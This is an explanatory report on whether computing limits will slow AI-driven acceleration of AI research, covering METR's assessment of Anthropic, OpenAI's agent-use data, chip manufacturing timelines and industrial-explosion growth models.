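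The futurist and novelist Naam (2026) uses the same model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* and reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with only about 1.7 times on Cunningham and colleagues' generous figure. If the other two numbers stay the same, Naam's estimate implies that those 16 points raised research productivity by a factor of only about 1.3 to 1.6. Most of the gap between the estimates could therefore come from how much AI helps researchers today, which is also the quantity with the weakest data. Naam still expects AI to improve much faster than nearly any other technology, and admits that his forecast could be wrong.

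Neither estimate shows that the loop will stay weak. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. But if labour and experiments are complements, the gain will fall once experiments are scarce relative to thinking. The loop could then rise above the threshold for a while and fall back below it.

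Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, finds an explosion more plausible in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), using a model that leaves out experiments. The model divides AI research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that still need people. For an explosion to happen, AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, or people become the bottleneck. The cost of running AI on the tasks it already does must also fall quickly enough, or there won't be enough chips for the growing number of tasks.

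Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a return that must exceed 1. He estimates how quickly AI takes over human tasks by combining the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete with data on how long research tasks take people.

| Requirement | Central estimate | 95 per cent range | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over human tasks | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
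| Both | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion. The result depends mostly on how fast AI becomes more efficient to run. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

His model sets σ at 0.61, but there σ measures how easily one research task replaces another, not directly how easily thinking replaces experiments. An explosion is possible despite the low value because the share of tasks that need people keeps shrinking. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, the weight of compute stays fixed. A low σ would matter much less there too if AI could steadily reduce the need for experiments as it reduces the need for people, but nobody has shown that AI can do this.

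Tadepalli calls experimental compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. His central estimate of the return, 1.07, would fall below 1 if σ were 1 and experiments had a weight of just 7 per cent.

### How to measure it

Cunningham and colleagues call the existing evidence on σ inconclusive and propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

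The managers' answers would help to estimate γ but would be of little use for estimating σ. With equal weights, doubling the researchers speeds up work by 33 per cent under Amdahl's law and by 41 per cent under Cobb-Douglas, a difference that managers could hardly judge. A larger change would be more informative. If a company cut some teams' compute by nine tenths and kept their staff, the teams' research effort would fall to 18 per cent of its old level under Amdahl's law and to 32 per cent under Cobb-Douglas. The trial would have to run long enough for the teams to change their methods, since Davidson's case depends on how well they adapt. It would also have to include ideas that work only in large models, or it would miss the experiments most likely to need the chips.

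## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: faster research on limited computing

Sharply increasing a company's research labour while keeping its computing fixed would test how far thinking can replace experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic came fairly close to this in 2026. AI agents took over much of their researchers' work, so research labour grew very quickly, while computing grew more slowly. If a shortage of experiments limits AI research, the companies' models should have improved much more slowly than their researchers' output grew.

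OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 provide a rough natural experiment. Epoch AI reports that both companies have been adding computing faster than the world as a whole. Anthropic also hired more people, and each company decided what outsiders could see.

### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported AI use across the company's whole research organisation. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth of users each used more than $7,000. Before June, the agents together ran for fewer hours than the staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

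If a day of an agent's work were worth as much as a day of a person's, research labour would have risen to 4.1 times the human total. With computing unchanged, and labour and computing weighted equally in the Cobb-Douglas formula, research effort would have about doubled. But nobody knows how much human work a day of agent work equals, because agents write code much faster than people but also fail more often.

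OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, reports that in October agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. When the task was to monitor a training run, they succeeded 79 per cent of the time, but when it was to write the code that serves models, they succeeded only 25 per cent of the time. If a project needed one task of each kind, and success at one didn't affect the other, agents would finish both unaided only about a fifth of the time. Researchers still kept increasing their use of agents, to a median of $2,400 a day, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the top researchers' use at $23,000.

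The number of experiments per active experimenter also rose through 2026, and in August it reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Use of agents increased over the same period, but OpenAI notes that its computing had grown significantly too. The count measures throughput, and OpenAI's September figures don't include how long an experiment takes.

OpenAI's infrastructure teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents learned to fix such problems, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Researchers with broken experiments can lose time finding the right colleague to help, so this probably reduced iteration time, at least for those experiments.

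### What moved least at OpenAI

OpenAI sorted its agents' output by stage of research, using a scheme from Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total.

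That fraction probably understates how much agents influence plans, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence while the project's code takes thousands of lines. OpenAI says that people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up. Over the six months to July, people also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

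OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. It calls computing another "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. In line with Amdahl's law, OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for code and experiments.

OpenAI's reallocation of chips in August gives some evidence of how scarce computing already was. On 7 August, after early tests suggested that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure research environments. Over the next week, in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the decline. These figures imply that the total fell by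 only about 2 per cent.

Researchers evidently had other experiments ready for the chips within days, which is consistent with ideas waiting for computing. However, these experiments may have been worth much less than the Astra experiments they replaced. A laboratory that can always find something to run on a spare chip may still have enough chips for its best ideas.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

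OpenAI's figures describe the work that goes into research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates the output of Anthropic's research. METR is a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models.

METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use AI for free. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask for or receive access to the models.

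Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and mark where they depended on hidden evidence, but outsiders can't check the conclusions. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety.

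The public estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later speedup look larger than it was. The unreleased models, however, strengthen the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone would also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise steady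 rate of progress.

After also considering the hidden evidence, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The judgement applies to well-specified tasks, where it is easy to tell whether an answer is right. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that the speedup from AI was "not yet by a factor of 2", and its own central estimate, given in a private version of the same report, was just below 2.

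METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said the biggest was probably hiring. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this guess substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

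AI was still mainly helping people do research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although staff had seen early signs of such contributions. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now they try many more.

If an experiment took two days to implement and one day to run, making the implementation ten times faster would make each round only 2.5 times faster. Research at either company could therefore speed up much less than programming, even without a shortage of chips.

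### From doubled progress back to a tenfold gain in labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that if Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, its researchers must be working about ten times as fast. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the hidden evidence.

Cotra supposes that training compute and algorithmic efficiency each used to double twice a year, so that effective compute doubled four times a year. To grow twice as fast, effective compute must double eight times a year. If training compute still supplies two of those doublings, algorithms must supply the other six, which means improving three times as fast as before. If algorithms had been responsible for two thirds of past progress instead of half, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow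 for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

To work out how much labour this takes, Cotra assumes the Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights:

software progress ∝ labour^0.5 × research compute^0.5

If research compute continues on its previous trend, labour has to increase by the square of the speedup. Making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

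Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner. In the past, hiring and more chips made up for the growing difficulty, and progress stayed roughly steady. A company that has moved at twice that pace for months has reached harder problems earlier, and needs still more labour to keep up its speed. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times to account for this, and says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

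The next table shows the calculation run forwards for a case in the middle of her range, assuming that algorithms used to account for two thirds of progress.

| Quantity | Compared with its old path | Why it is lower than the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Research labour | 10 times | |
| Labour after allowing for harder ideas | 6.25 times | the easy ideas run out sooner |
| Algorithmic progress | 2.5 times | research compute has not sped up |
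| Capability progress | 2 times | training compute has not sped up |

The largest reduction, from 6.25 to 2.5, comes from the need for experiments, and it would be larger if compute mattered more. If compute had the weight of two thirds that Ho and Whitfill estimated from AI companies' spending, a 2.5-fold speedup would need about 16 times (2.5³) as much labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

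A tenfold increase in labour is a strong claim. Cotra compares it to putting Anthropic's researchers in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. In April, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed a similar test for a fourfold gain in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. For the gain to be that large, Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its current AI tools and having staff who worked without AI but did everything, including meetings, reading and thinking, four times as fast. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were already that useful.

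Cotra points to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. Staff answered the polls with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treats the results as very loose evidence. Staff may also have been thinking of the parts of their job where AI helps most. Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but writing code is only part of a researcher's job.

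Cotra thinks the gains could compound, since better models would speed up the researchers further. She writes that a naive extrapolation of this leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation holds only if research labour keeps growing fast enough to offset all three losses in the table.

### Tadepalli's objection about research compute

Cotra keeps research compute on its old path. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had every reason to increase it. Researchers who can test more ideas have more use for chips, and METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute. Tadepalli uses a model from Greenblatt in which:

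software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes labour k times as productive. If each additional chip costs the same as the last, the company should keep adding research compute until the next chip is worth only what it costs. In this model, that happens when compute has also grown k times. Software progress then rises by a factor of k^0.55 × k^0.45, which equals k. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain and compute for 45 per cent.

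Tadepalli applies this split to the 80 per cent of the acceleration that METR credited to AI. This reduces AI's share of the total acceleration to 44 per cent and attributes 36 per cent to research compute. The other 20 per cent is still attributed to factors such as hiring.

The objection also weakens the case for a tenfold gain. If labour and research compute rise together, each has to grow only 2.5 times for algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, before accounting for new ideas becoming harder to find. If compute only follows its earlier trend, Cotra's formula requires 6.25 times the labour.

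Statements from Anthropic's staff support Tadepalli's account of how the research works. One researcher told METR that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which succeed. Another reported being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". These remarks suggest that easier programming increased the demand for experiments, but they don't show how much research compute Anthropic added. Tadepalli infers the increase from the company's incentives.

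He acknowledges that the result depends on what additional chips cost. Anthropic has to buy them or take them from training and paying customers, and either option may become more expensive as the company needs more chips. The table applies his calculation to different rates of increase. Its last column shows AI's part of the combined gain multiplied by METR's 80 per cent.

| Rise in the cost of one more chip each time research compute doubles | AI's share of the gain from labour and compute | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
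|---|---|---|
| none | 55% | 44% |
| 15% | 63% | 50% |
| 50% | 72% | 57% |
| 100% | 78% | 62% |
| 150% | 81% | 64% |

A rise of only 15 per cent would bring AI's share back to half, so Tadepalli's claim that it is below half is fragile. His broader point is more robust, because research compute accounts for a good part of the gain in every row. Compute's share would be larger if labour and compute were complements, as he thinks the staff's remarks suggest. He finds that AI's share of the combined gain would then stay below 75 per cent even if the cost quadrupled with every doubling.

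Tadepalli finds it implausible that Anthropic moved its chips slowly enough for AI to deserve 80 per cent of the combined gain, which is METR's figure. He calculates that the company must have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, yet dividing up computing is one of the main decisions a frontier AI company makes. A much higher weight for labour would also support METR's figure, but AI companies appear to spend more on research compute than on staff, which suggests a lower weight.

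Part of the disagreement is about how to divide the credit between AI and compute. If Anthropic bought more research chips only because AI agents had produced more ideas to test, METR could reasonably credit AI with the whole gain, as Tadepalli suggests it may have done. But the division matters for predicting the speed of self-improvement, because a company that can't get more chips loses the part of the gain that came from compute, however good its agents become. Tadepalli therefore thinks his result strengthens the case for regulations that restrict research compute.

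### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expected a large gain in 2026 but doubted that it would lead to an explosion in AI progress. In *Lossy self-improvement*, an Interconnects essay from before these figures appeared, he argues that an explosion needs a closed loop in which each model improves the next by more than it was improved itself, without losing efficiency. He expects friction to prevent this and progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

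Some of the friction comes from having to improve many things at once. Agents are good at raising a single score, such as how well a model predicts text, but users may not find the higher-scoring model more useful. According to Lambert, more than 90 per cent of the challenge in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, which developers must gain without making the model worse at other things. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show how well the gains carry over to messier work like this.

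Lambert considers the diminishing returns from parallel agents the biggest problem. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, but few people could manage 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Agents built on similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. He concludes that the intuition of the best few researchers and the time experiments take will be the final bottlenecks.

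Agents could relieve the management problem by assigning work to other agents, as OpenAI's agents already do. Lambert replies that the agents will soon have the same trouble finding enough good tasks. OpenAI's data fit his account so far, since planning was still a minimal part of what its agents produced. But that could also be because OpenAI had only begun to delegate planning to them.

He also mentions politics inside companies, where people will continue to decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of chips. He doesn't think this slows research much, but it makes it unlikely that AI systems could use those chips entirely on their own.

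METR's finding doesn't refute the prediction of linear progress, because its main estimate compares one steady rate with another. Scores that rise twice as fast for a year could reflect continuing acceleration or a single change in slope followed by a new straight line. Lambert doesn't estimate how large the losses are, so his argument doesn't imply any particular slope for that line.

### Is a bottleneck already visible?

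Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz draws the same conclusion but regrets that Anthropic removed the analysis behind it. METR saw evidence that its readers can't see, so its view deserves some weight. But Tadepalli points out that the finding would also be true if experiments were essential and Anthropic could keep buying enough chips to run them. The finding therefore doesn't show that research could keep accelerating without more computing.

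The gap between tenfold labour and doubled progress may not show that a bottleneck has already appeared. Experiments explain only part of the gap, while harder ideas and training compute explain the rest. The argument is also partly circular, because Cotra derived the tenfold figure from the doubling by assuming that research compute matters as much as labour. The figure therefore cannot be evidence for that assumption. The only other support for the tenfold figure is the staff poll. If Tadepalli is right that research compute grew too, the gain in labour may have been much smaller than tenfold, and the gap narrower.

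Even a precise measurement of the gap would not reveal a ceiling. The next table shows how much research labour is needed at different values of σ, the elasticity of substitution, if research compute stays on its old path and the weights are equal. It again assumes that algorithms accounted for two thirds of earlier progress, and it leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

| σ | Twice the old pace | Three times | Four times |
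|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 6 times the labour | 16 times | 30 times |
| 0.83 | 8 times | 27 times | 75 times |
| 0.71 | 11 times | 117 times | 73,000 times |
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | impossible | impossible | impossible |

At twice the old pace, the first three rows differ by less than a factor of two, far less than the uncertainty about how productive agents have made researchers. At four times the old pace, they differ by a factor of more than 2,000. Another year or two of rapid growth in agents' abilities could therefore be much more informative than the past year, if outsiders also learn how much research compute grew.

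Amdahl's law with equal weights limits capability progress to about 1.7 times the old pace. METR's estimate of 1.9 times would rule out that limit if labour alone had caused the speedup. But METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3, and extra research compute could have accounted for the difference between 1.7 and 1.9.

The public data are too weak to establish whether experiments will stop the acceleration, but they show fairly well that computing already affects how much the companies gain from agents. OpenAI calls it a gating factor, an Anthropic researcher calls it one of two remaining bottlenecks, and OpenAI reassigned the chips it took from Astra within a week. The data also show no sign that progress has stopped responding to additional labour. A doubling is more than Naam's estimate of a weak feedback loop would suggest, though METR's lower figure of 1.3 would fit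 it well.

The most useful missing numbers are the growth in research compute and the time a typical experiment takes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate computing, how much research AI does, and how well people oversee it. Anthropic also published a first snapshot of its own figures. If companies published such reports every few months and listed research compute separately, outsiders could test Tadepalli's assumption directly. To show whether researchers were waiting for chips or for runs that more chips could not shorten, companies would also have to publish how long experiments spend in the queue and how long they run.

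For now, OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their computing faster than the world's total grows, because most AI chips belong to others. Epoch AI expects this to become harder within a few years. As the leading companies take up more of the world's supply, their growth will depend more on how fast manufacturers can make new chips.

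## Making chips and building data centres

AI companies that need more computing power than already exists must wait for manufacturers to make more chips and for builders to house and power them. So far, AI has mainly shortened chip design, the step before manufacturing. OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, took nine months to design but will take longer than that to get from the finished design into data centres.

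### One chip from design to use

Jalapeño is an inference chip, which runs finished models instead of training new ones. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) reports that OpenAI began hiring the team in mid-2024 and reached *tape-out*, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory, about 16 months later. That puts tape-out in late 2025. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) puts the time from initial design to tape-out at nine months. In August 2026, OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production and planned to start using it by the end of the year, roughly 14 months after tape-out.

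During those months, specialists first make the *masks*, which work like stencils for projecting the circuit onto silicon. The factory then builds the circuit on a wafer, a thin silicon disc that holds many chips. Machines add a film of material, project a pattern onto it, etch part of it away, clean the wafer and start again on the next layer, for hundreds of steps. Other machines cut the wafer into chips, connect each chip to its memory and wiring in a package, and test it. The times below are rough norms for an advanced chip, except for Jalapeño's design time.

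| Stage | Time | What sets the time |
|---|---|---|
| Design and verification | 9 months for Jalapeño, often longer | thinking and computing |
| Making the masks | a few weeks | processing and queues |
| Processing the wafers | 3 to 5 months | processing and queues |
| Packaging and testing | 1 to 2 months | processing and queues |
| Qualifying a new design | several months | slow tests and repairs |
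| Installing servers in a finished building | weeks to months | handling |

Wafers spend much of their time in the factory waiting for a machine. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait is:

wait = processing time × u / (1 − u)

Here u is the share of time the machine is busy. At 60 per cent, a wafer waits for 1.5 times its processing time, and at 90 per cent it waits for nine times its processing time. Real factories control the flow of wafers and have shorter queues than this, but they face the same tradeoff. Their machines are so expensive that owners keep them busy, which raises throughput but lengthens iteration time. A factory can rush a few urgent wafers past the queues, but not all of them.

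During qualification, chipmakers commonly run samples hot for about 1,000 hours, or six weeks, to predict how the chips will age over several years. This test is already a proxy, like the 100-cycle battery test.

A new design usually goes through the factory at least twice, first as samples and then in quantity. Each pass through wafer processing and packaging takes four to seven months, so two passes would account for most of Jalapeño's 14 months. If the samples have a serious fault, the engineers must correct the design and make new samples, which adds months. AI that finds faults before tape-out could remove a whole pass, and so could save more time than AI that only designs faster.

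### What faster design saves

OpenAI says that its models helped the Jalapeño team explore designs, shorten verification and fit more computing into the chip. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* also credits the speed to OpenAI's partner Broadcom, which had years of experience with similar chips and a decade of work on packaging. OpenAI initially said the nine months ran from "design to production", but they ended at tape-out, when the finished design is sent for manufacturing.

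How long the design would have taken without AI is unknown. The next table uses an assumed figure of 18 months and leaves the 14 months after tape-out unchanged.

| Design time | From first design to first use | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 32 months | 1 |
| 9 months | 23 months | 1.4 |
| 1 month | 15 months | 2.1 |
| none | 14 months | 2.3 |

Halving the design time makes the whole project only 1.4 times faster, as Amdahl's law implies. AI can also shorten some of the work after tape-out. OpenAI's models helped engineers get the first chips running. They also helped the team adapt three more language models to Jalapeño within two months. That work takes thinking and programming, so faster AI should keep shortening it.

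OpenAI's work with the chip company AMD aims to improve chip designs as well as speed up the design process. In November 2026, OpenAI said it was applying the approach it had used on Jalapeño to AMD's hardware. According to Webindia123's *AI models deliver up to 14% chip design gains in AMD collaboration* (2026), the models improved performance, power use and chip area by up to 14 per cent on designs for AMD's flagship graphics processors, the type of chip that does most AI work. AMD's engineers had already heavily optimised these designs. OpenAI says this was roughly a year of progress in less than five months, which would be at least 2.4 times the usual pace.

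The models rewrote the code that describes the circuits. Software from the design-tool company Synopsys then checked that each new version behaved like the original and estimated its speed, power use and area. A model can try many changes this way without making a chip. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacturing and saved others for later versions. On Jalapeño, the models' changes had cut the area of basic circuit elements by about 13 per cent in one computing unit and 10 per cent in another, and engineers confirmed the improvements on the finished chips.

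A better chip design increases the world's computing power only as factories make new chips. Davidson and colleagues estimate from the growth of Nvidia's sales that factories take about a year to make as many AI chips as already exist. If every chip made in that year were 14 per cent faster, total computing power at the end of the year would be only 7 per cent higher than with the old design. A design that was twice as fast would raise the total by 50 per cent, because half of the chips in use would still be old ones. A company could get a larger gain sooner by reserving the new chips for its most important training runs. Either way, a better design increases the computing power that existing factories can produce, without the need for new factories.

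### Building factories and data centres

Making many more chips eventually requires more factories. *The AI industrial explosion*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that most factories take one to two years to build, and that large ones take about six months with the best current practice. Chip factories take longer because their owners have to build extremely clean rooms, install hundreds of specialised machines and adjust the process until enough of the chips work.

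| Project | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's car factory in Shanghai | 168 days | construction |
| TSMC's chip factory in Kumamoto, Japan | about 2 years 8 months | start of construction to volume production |
| TSMC's first chip factory in Arizona | about 3.5 years | start of construction to volume production |
| xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis | 122 days | fitting out an existing building |

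The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, although the Kumamoto factory makes older types. Part of the delay comes from waiting for machines. The post gives lead times of weeks for standard machinery and more than a year for some specialised equipment. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns and come only from the Dutch company ASML. ASML could not make many more of them unless its suppliers expanded too.

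A data centre can go up much faster than a chip factory if the chips and power are available. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, saved time by using an empty factory, and brought in gas turbines because the grid could not supply enough power at first. By the post's estimates, the building, cooling, power equipment and networking add more than half to the price of the servers, and a server with eight AI chips needs about 12 kilowatts. A one-gigawatt data centre can power roughly 80,000 such servers. Connecting a data centre that large to the grid can take years if the region needs new power lines or power plants.

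OpenAI's agreement with AMD shows the scale of current plans. The companies announced in October 2025 that OpenAI would deploy six gigawatts of AMD's chips. AMD expects the first of them to come online in the second half of 2026, about a year after the announcement.

Shortages also cause delays. Demand from AI data centres has made memory chips scarce, and one commenter on the LessWrong post suggests looking at memory to see what happens when demand rises too quickly. Manufacturers can switch existing production from phones and laptops to AI faster than they can build factories, but only until they have no more production to switch. Past growth in AI chips may therefore have been easier to achieve than the same growth would be later.

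### Three feedback loops

AI could speed up computing by improving chips and factories as well as algorithms. Davidson and colleagues divide this process into three feedback loops.

| Loop | What AI would do | Main wait | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | improve algorithms, data and training | about 3 months to train a model | about 50% |
| Chip technology | improve chips and the machines that make them | months to change factories, many months to make the chips | about 65% |
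| Chip production | run and build factories with robots | years to build new factories | about 80% |

Each loop in the table requires more physical work than the one above it. A new algorithm can run on existing chips, a new chip has to be made in a factory, and increasing production requires new factories. The delay also varies within a loop. A factory can start making a new chip design within weeks, but an advance in lithography doesn't help until ASML has built the new machine and a chipmaker has installed it.

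Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software work first, then chip engineering, then chip production. AI companies have direct access to their own software work and can record it as training data. Chip engineers often pass on their skills from person to person, and many of their ideas need physical tests. Chip production requires capable robots, which have improved more slowly than software.

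The last column gives the authors' rough odds that each round of progress would come faster than the one before. Software has the shortest waits but the lowest odds, because new ideas may become harder to find. In chip technology, doubling research effort has historically produced about five doublings in computing per dollar. In chip production, twice as many robots could build new robots twice as fast, without any new ideas. The authors put the odds at about 75 per cent for software and chip technology together, and 90 per cent for all three loops. These figures leave out regulation and conflict.

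The loops could also reach physical limits. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates how far each loop could raise effective compute.

They estimate how much software could improve by comparing AI with people. A person's brain does the equivalent of about 10²⁴ operations as the person grows up and learns. If the first AI as capable as top human experts takes 10²⁹ operations to train, matching the brain's efficiency would make training 100,000 times more efficient. They think better data and algorithms could multiply that gain by another 10⁴ to 10¹², for a total of 10⁹ to 10¹⁷ and a middle estimate of 10¹³. The top of that range is 100 million times the bottom, and the comparison assumes that one operation on a chip is worth about as much as one in a brain.

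The estimate for chips has a firmer basis in physics. Erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, which allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. Davidson and colleagues assume ten erasures per operation, so the limit is 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about three million times today's level of about 10¹³. They expect present kinds of chips to improve only about 200-fold. Computing that avoids erasing information could in principle exceed the limit.

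The third estimate is based on energy. AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, and that share could perhaps rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now. Together, these increases could power about 300,000 times as many chips like today's. Collecting all of the Sun's output in space would multiply that number by another billion.

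None of these limits is close enough to stop an acceleration soon. The time needed to make chips and build factories matters more at first, and Davidson and colleagues describe three ways it could affect progress. In the first, advances in software and chip technology are too weak to cause an acceleration by themselves, so progress starts at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up as factories multiply. In the second, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and further growth depends on adding chips and factories. In the third, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to produce chips and build factories much more quickly. This case requires AI to shorten physical work using mostly existing factories.

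### How fast could factories multiply?

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) considers what would happen if AI and robots could do all physical work, including making more robots. In the first stage, people would still do the work, but AI would direct each person through a phone or headset and reorganise whole companies. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from better workers, threefold from better management, and twofold from office workers moving to manual jobs. Robots would then replace people, and much later, atomic-scale machines might replace those robots.

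The number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years. Forethought estimates that robots making more robots could at first double their number in about a year. American manufacturers produce about half as much value each year as their buildings and machines are worth, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Better management by AI could reduce that to a year or less.

The second calculation starts with a $100,000 robot that works around the clock and does as much as workers earning $240,000 a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Allowing for new factories and the extra cost of building quickly raises the payback time to one to two years, and cheap AI labour lowers it to about one year. Forethought is tentative about these estimates, and at one point in its appendix it concludes that the first doublings would take "a few years".

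The manufacturing calculation has a further weakness. It treats a dollar's worth of food or medicine as if it could become a dollar's worth of new factory. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, avoids this by using US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. Binder adds robots and computers in place of workers, and finds the mix of industries that would grow fastest if they put all their output into expansion. With a single industry, the calculation would be:

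g = s / k

doubling time = ln(2) / g

Here g is the growth rate, s is the share of output left after replacing materials and worn-out equipment, and k is the value of the factories and robots needed for each dollar of yearly output. Suppose an automated industry makes $100 million of machines a year, uses $40 million of them to replace what it consumes, and needs $75 million of factories and robots. Then g = s/k = 0.6/0.75 = 0.8 a year, and the industry doubles in size in about ten months.

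Binder calculates about a year for the real mix of industries, and less than two years after including construction delays. Delays sacrifice more growth when the economy is growing fast, because equipment tied up in unfinished buildings can't produce anything yet. An economy growing at 0.8 a year would grow nearly fivefold during a two-year project. *The AI industrial explosion*, which sets out the calculation at greater length, assumes that robots working day and night could finish most buildings in three to six months.

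Those speeds apply after the economy has changed its mix of industries. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools, and Binder expects the first doubling of total production to take several years. Even with heavy investment, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. An AI company that needed power for new data centres would therefore have to outbid other users or wait.

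Binder deliberately assumes no new technology, but better technology could speed up growth. Forethought looks at how costs fell in other industries as production grew, and concludes that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the number of robots rises about 500-fold in a little over five years. It rises about 45-fold in the same time if the growth rate doubles after every five doublings.

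Forethought thinks doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These animals show that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but flies feed on material that other organisms have already made, and making chips requires lithography machines, which also have to be manufactured.

### Reasons for doubt

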